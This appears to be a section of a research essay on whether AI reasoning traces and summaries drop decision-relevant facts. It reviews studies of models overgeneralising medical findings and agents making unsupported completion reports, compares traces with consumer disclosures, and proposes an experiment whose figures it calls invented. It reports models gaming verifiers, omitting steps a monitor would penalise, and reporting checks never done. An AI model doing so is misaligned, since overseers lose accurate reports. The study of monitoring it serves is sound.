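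- made a general claim about a whole group, without a number or a word such as "many"
- described the result in the present tense
- recommended an action

One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. It had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised this as showing that dulaglutide was an effective and safe treatment option for them. The summary left out the dose, the duration, the placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it added the word "safe", which wasn't in the original conclusion.

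By these criteria, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion. Depending on the prompt, 65 to 80 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries had one, as did 46 to 87 of DeepSeek's and 76 to 93 of LLaMA 3.3's. The three Claude models ranged from 19 to 40 and didn't differ significantly from the originals in the main analysis. Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the number fell from 31 to 24.

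Careless rewording could also make a broad conclusion narrower, for instance by changing the present tense to the past. The raw counts make the difference between broadening and narrowing look larger than it is, because models could broaden 80 of the medical abstracts but narrow only 20. The table counts broadened summaries out of those 80 and narrowed ones out of those 20, all written in response to a plain request for a summary.

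| Model | Narrow conclusions made broad | Broad conclusions made narrow |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 of 80 (89%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 of 80 (60%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 of 80 (36%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 of 80 (33%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 of 80 (28%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 of 80 (18%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

LLaMA 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o clearly tended to broaden conclusions. For ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the difference is small enough to be chance.

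These rates probably overstate how often a summary lost something that would matter to a doctor. In one example, DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" but kept the patients, the comparison and the outcome. That is a much smaller change than dropping the dose and duration from a summary of a drug trial. The models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not describe current models.

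A short summary can keep these limits. For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also examined summaries that medical experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a broad conclusion. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had almost five times the odds of containing one compared with the experts' summaries.

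Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that human raters may have caused the problem during training by preferring confident, broad answers. They didn't test this, but it fits what Wen and colleagues found when they trained models on human approval. The easiness effect may also make laypeople less likely to look up the original.

### Whether qualifications and risks go first

None of these studies marked the important facts in the full record before reading the summary, so none can show whether summaries drop a larger share of qualifications and risks than of everything else. Peters and Chin-Yee measured only how broad the conclusions were, and the overclaiming study measured only whether agents disclosed unread files. Both show that important facts often go missing, but trivial facts may go missing just as often or more. *AgentSWE* is better evidence of selection, because all the unsupported reports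 it found made the work look more complete than it was. The providers' safety filters are selective by design, since they remove passages based on content. If a trace includes a plan to do something harmful, the filter might hide the passage an outside monitor most needs.

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) tests more directly which omissions matter. It compares the instructions a reader gives after seeing only an agent's report with those given after the missing facts are restored. A fact counts as decision-relevant if restoring it changes the instructions. The study also evaluates reports under a limit on total length, so adding one fact can mean cutting another. It says that MED-OMIT, by Schumacher and colleagues (2025), similarly links facts missing from medical summaries to simulated later decisions.

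Companies that keep their models' full traces could run the same test on reasoning summaries. They would give a monitor the summary, add back one missing step, and check whether the monitor changes its verdict. To measure selection, they would also have to calculate how much of the padding the summary dropped.

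## Does the comparison with consumer disclosure hold for trained models?

Researchers have warned for years that information about AI could fail the public in the same ways as privacy policies and food labels. They mostly meant documents and explanations that companies give to outsiders. A reasoning trace is different because the model uses it to reach its answer and training can change its contents, so the warnings only partly apply.

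### Published comparisons

In an early warning, *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale argued that pursuing a legal right to explanations of automated decisions under EU data protection law could create a "transparency fallacy", an illusion that people have a remedy. Public Knowledge, a US advocacy group, compared transparency about algorithms with the American approach to online privacy, in which companies give notice and users choose. Both approaches depend on users understanding what companies tell them.

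The most detailed comparison is by Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. They compare laws on disclosing AI training data with US nutrition labels and find three gaps:

- The required information may not serve the law's purpose. California makes developers post a general summary of their training data, but nobody can learn from a summary whether the data included their own personal details.
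- Regulators may not check it. In 1994, US officials sampled foods at random and found that 48% of labels misstated vitamin A and C content. The agencies later gave up on such sampling.
- Accurate information may change nothing, because consumers can't absorb it or have no better product to choose.

Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for intermediaries, such as journalists and academics, who can interpret them for the public. A reasoning model's monitor is such an intermediary, since it reads long traces so that people don't have to.

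In a separate study of 100 organisations, Wulf and Seizov found that the AI disclosures required by EU law were often vague and incomplete. In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc and colleagues (2023) respond to such criticism by arguing that disclosure is necessary, though not sufficient, for holding AI developers and users accountable. The same is true of traces, because a trace with missing steps can still give a monitor more information than the answer alone.

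The experiment closest to the problem of omitted steps comes from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, showed 8,860 UK adults five imaginary credit decisions made with the help of an algorithm. Participants saw each applicant's details and an explanation, then accepted or challenged the decision. In one case, the algorithm had wrongly rejected someone because it ignored an income of £280,000.

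When the explanation listed all the data available to the algorithm, 51% of participants challenged this decision. When it listed only the factors the algorithm had used and how important each was, the share was 11 percentage points lower. The shorter list was accurate, and the applicant's details still included the income, but fewer people noticed that the algorithm should have considered it.

The shorter list can't explain the whole effect, because the explanation also added information about how the algorithm worked. Adding the exact decision rule to another version made people even worse at spotting wrong decisions. Belton and colleagues suggest that such details lead people to check whether the algorithm followed its rule instead of whether the rule made sense. A monitor could make the same mistake by checking the arithmetic in a dose calculation but not whether the patient should take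 the drug.

### Where the two cases differ

A seller profits when customers miss a bad term, but a model has no product to sell, and training responds only to what the reward measures. A trained model is therefore less likely than a seller to omit damaging facts, unless a grader penalizes them, as happened in Google's training run. But it is more likely to omit difficult facts, because training can remove any step that lowers the reward overall, while a seller has no reason to hide a complicated term that favours the customer.

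Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, describe how a conflict of interest affects explanations. Suppose a bank refuses a loan and must tell the applicant what change would have reversed the decision. In one credit dataset, the researchers found more than 100 such changes for each person, so a bank could truthfully give whichever was hardest to contest. A developer looking for faults in its own model has no such motive, but a verifier that scores many traces can still produce a similar result, because training favours the version the verifier accepts most readily.

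A disclosure is also separate from the product it describes. Deleting a fee from a summary box doesn't change the fee, but deleting a written step can make a model's answer wrong. A model is therefore less likely to omit steps it has to write out to get the answer right, but this doesn't apply to steps it can do silently or to an explanation written after the answer. Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that the usual ways of explaining AI decisions often can't reveal the actual reasons for them.

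Traces that help a model work may be hard for people to read. Bhambri and colleagues found that raw traces from DeepSeek R1 took more effort to read and caused more frustration than verifiably correct traces generated by an algorithm. Rewarding a model for traces that please readers could therefore make the traces less useful to the model.

Consumers often don't read disclosures, and some would rather not know what they say. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, people acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of who would repay. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions but avoided the explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers. A monitor has no such financial incentive and can process every word of a trace, although it may not understand all of them.

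If the monitor's score counts towards the reward, this thorough reading makes the model more likely to omit steps. A seller gains nothing by deleting a clause that nobody reads, but a model can gain reward by omitting a line that the verifier would mark down, as in the colchicine example.

Change is also faster in training than in consumer disclosure. New pension fees in Mexico took effect about six months after the regulator changed its index, and India's regulator took 22 months to close the gap that fund companies were using. Experiments with tandem training showed that training can change a model's writing within 20 updates. This speed makes omission more likely while the reward stays fixed, because the model can learn to exploit a gap before anyone examines the traces. But a developer can also retrain a verifier much faster than a regulator can rewrite a form, so the speed becomes an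 advantage if the developer keeps finding what the verifier misses.

A developer can rerun a model with one input changed, such as the colchicine in a patient's file, but nobody can make a pension firm set its fees again with only the index changed. Reruns can expose an omitted step even when the trace gives no sign of it, which makes the omission less likely to last. The developer still has to change the training to restore the step.

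Bordt and colleagues also conclude that testing an algorithm's decisions directly is usually better than testing its explanations. Their results suggest that the developer should repeat the tests after further training. Fewer than half of the explanations that worked for one credit model worked for another trained on the same data, even when both models made the same decision.

Developers can also look for the cause of a missing step in their own records. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue that an explanation of a model isn't enough for people to judge whether its rules are justified, and that they also need to know how its makers developed it. Here, developers would need to find out whether the reward favoured traces without the step.

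### How much the comparison can explain

The best argument for the comparison is that omission doesn't require a motive. In both cases, someone judges a short text by what it contains and can easily miss an absent fact unless they already know to look for it. A regulator whose index overlooks a group of savers and a verifier with no knowledge of pharmacology can both reward the wrong thing, even though the model may have no motive at all, let alone the pension firm's financial one.

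The best argument against the comparison is that consumer research contains hardly any examples of a reward for simplicity removing a fact. The pension firms in Mexico and the fund companies in India changed their fees to suit the rules, but their documents still listed the fees. In the experiments with shorter notices, researchers wrote the texts themselves, without a process that rewarded some versions over others across thousands of attempts. A summary box also computes nothing, so it has no counterpart to the steps that a model must write to get the answer right.

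The comparison with consumer disclosure is more useful for judging whether readers will notice an omission than for estimating how often training will cause one. Its value for trained models depends on whether researchers can use it to make testable predictions.

### Four predictions

If the comparison holds, rare conditions should disappear first, because they matter for few of the people or questions that a short text has to cover. According to slides by the law professor Selbst (2023), a US lender that refuses credit must give all the principal reasons. The official guidance adds that more than four are unlikely to help, which is almost a cap. A fifth reason could be the only one a particular applicant can act on. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) compares these credit notices with newer AI explanations, which also highlight selected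 factors.

There is little evidence for the prediction that rare steps are removed first. Readers of a phone contract who were given a table of key terms knew less about the terms outside the table, and a model's summary of a drug trial left out the dose and the duration. But neither study compared rare conditions with common ones. The main reason to expect rare steps to be removed first is still the calculation for the colchicine check.

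If the comparison holds, content will also move to wherever the score doesn't measure it. Mexican pension firms moved their charges from the flow fee to the balance fee, and a model trained to fool a verifier moved its mistakes from the arithmetic to its reading of the question. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) cites a similar problem with public report cards for healthcare providers, which influenced care but also encouraged providers to be selective about the patients they took. It warns that AI developers can be selective in model cards, the documents they write to describe their models.

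This prediction has the best support of the four, but those being scored can also respond by adding content. Shen and colleagues note that after US labels had to list sesame as an allergen, more foods listed it as an ingredient, since companies were less likely to be punished for reporting too much. In one experiment, a lenient verifier similarly led models to cite nearly every feature behind a decision.

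The third prediction is that readers will become more confident than they should. This happened to readers of shortened phone contracts and to participants in the credit experiment. In that experiment, all three explanations of how the algorithm worked made people worse at judging its decisions overall, but the share who felt confident about challenging a decision rose by 4 to 6 percentage points.

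People reviewing AI work show the same gap between confidence and accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface for checking what AI agents had done. The interface made reviews faster but didn't meaningfully improve people's verdicts. Confidence rose most, by 0.85 standard deviations, when people approved a wrong result.

Missing steps seem especially hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people an AI's moral judgement of a situation, with an image and a reasoning trace, and asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Only 39% said yes when an important step was missing, compared with 69% for a contradiction and 66% for an invented detail. 16% said yes even when the trace was intact. Removing the step lowered average trust only from 3.2 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale.

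AI models given the same task also caught omissions much less reliably than other errors, which is the more worrying result for automated monitoring. The wording of the question may have contributed in both cases, since a reader could notice a missing step and reasonably not call it a factual or logical error. A monitor explicitly told to look for gaps might do better.

Traces may still help readers more than these results suggest. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates science and mathematics questions from a difficult engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned money for correctly judging whether an answer was right. The figures for wrong answers below are derived from the study's accuracy rates.

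| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. These figures support that conclusion better for one-sided arguments than for full traces, which increased acceptance of right answers by 15 points but of wrong answers by only 2. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the differences in the last column could all be due to chance.

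The fourth prediction is that choosing content by testing decisions will prevent the loss. Belton and colleagues recommend testing what consumers decide instead of relying on what they say about an explanation, because participants in their study were more likely to find the less effective explanations sufficient. For models, a reward for citing exactly the features behind a decision improved the explanations, whereas checking only the decision taught the model almost nothing. None of these studies checked whether a text whose content was chosen by testing decisions loses fewer important facts than other texts.

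### A proposed experiment

The following experiment is a proposal, and all its numbers are invented. It would test whether pressure for simpler traces removes decision-relevant steps faster than other text.

The researchers would start with one open reasoning model and several thousand medication questions with known answers. They would keep 500 questions for testing, many of which depend on a rare interaction or an unusual condition. Before training, the model would write a trace for each test question. Pharmacists would correct these traces, add any missing steps and mark the steps that would change their verdict on the answer. Two pharmacists would mark each trace independently, because they may disagree about which steps matter.

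The researchers would then train copies of the model in five ways, with several runs of each:

- a reward for right answers only, as a control
- the same reward with a length penalty
- the same reward with a score from a weak verifier that never changes
- the same reward with a score from a weak verifier that the researchers keep retraining, using traces from other questions with an important step deleted
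- a reward for helping several weaker listeners reach the right answer from part of the trace

The listeners should be unable to answer the rare questions without help.

The researchers would compare versions of the models that are equally accurate. Otherwise, a model that had become worse at the task could seem to be hiding reasoning it had stopped doing. They would also report accuracy on the rare questions separately.

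As before, *d* and *p* are the shares of marked and unmarked steps that a trace has lost. If *d*<sub>0</sub> and *p*<sub>0</sub> are the same shares for the control, then the extra loss of marked steps is

$$\Delta = (d - p) - (d_0 - p_0)$$

A step would count as present if the new trace made the same point, even in different words. A model could do most of this matching, but pharmacists would need to check a large sample, because a model was unreliable at a similar task in the study of coding agents' reports.

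A small model and a group of pharmacists with one minute per trace, neither involved in the training, would then act as monitors. Each would see equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and the researchers would compare how many wrong answers they caught while rejecting 5% of the right ones. Without a fixed rate of false alarms, a monitor could seem to improve just by rejecting more answers. The monitors would also rate their confidence.

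Here are two possible results for the length penalty, next to the control:

| Result | *d* | *p* | Δ | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10% | 20% | 0 | 60% |
| Length penalty, supporting the worry | 45% | 40% | +15 points | 40% |
| Length penalty, against the worry | 12% | 60% | −38 points | 65% |

In the second row, the penalty removes marked steps disproportionately, and the monitors miss more wrong answers. In the third, it mostly removes padding and makes monitoring easier. Δ isn't enough by itself, because a penalty that removed half of the marked steps and 60% of the rest would have a Δ of zero and could still do serious harm.

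The worry would gain more support if the fixed verifier had a similar effect to the length penalty, and if rare marked steps disappeared more often than common ones. The prediction about tested decisions would gain support if the retrained verifier and the listeners preserved those steps. The worry would be much weaker if marked steps survived about as well under every reward as in the control, and monitors caught at least as many wrong answers. If monitors did equally well without many of the marked steps, either they had never used those steps or the pharmacists had marked the wrong ones.

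The researchers would also rerun each question with the key fact changed, to see whether the model was still doing a check it no longer wrote out. The two tests that Lewis-Lim and colleagues used could supplement these reruns.

The reruns matter most for the retrained verifier, because training on its score could teach the model to report checks it never did. The marked step would then seem to survive, but removing colchicine wouldn't change the recommendation.
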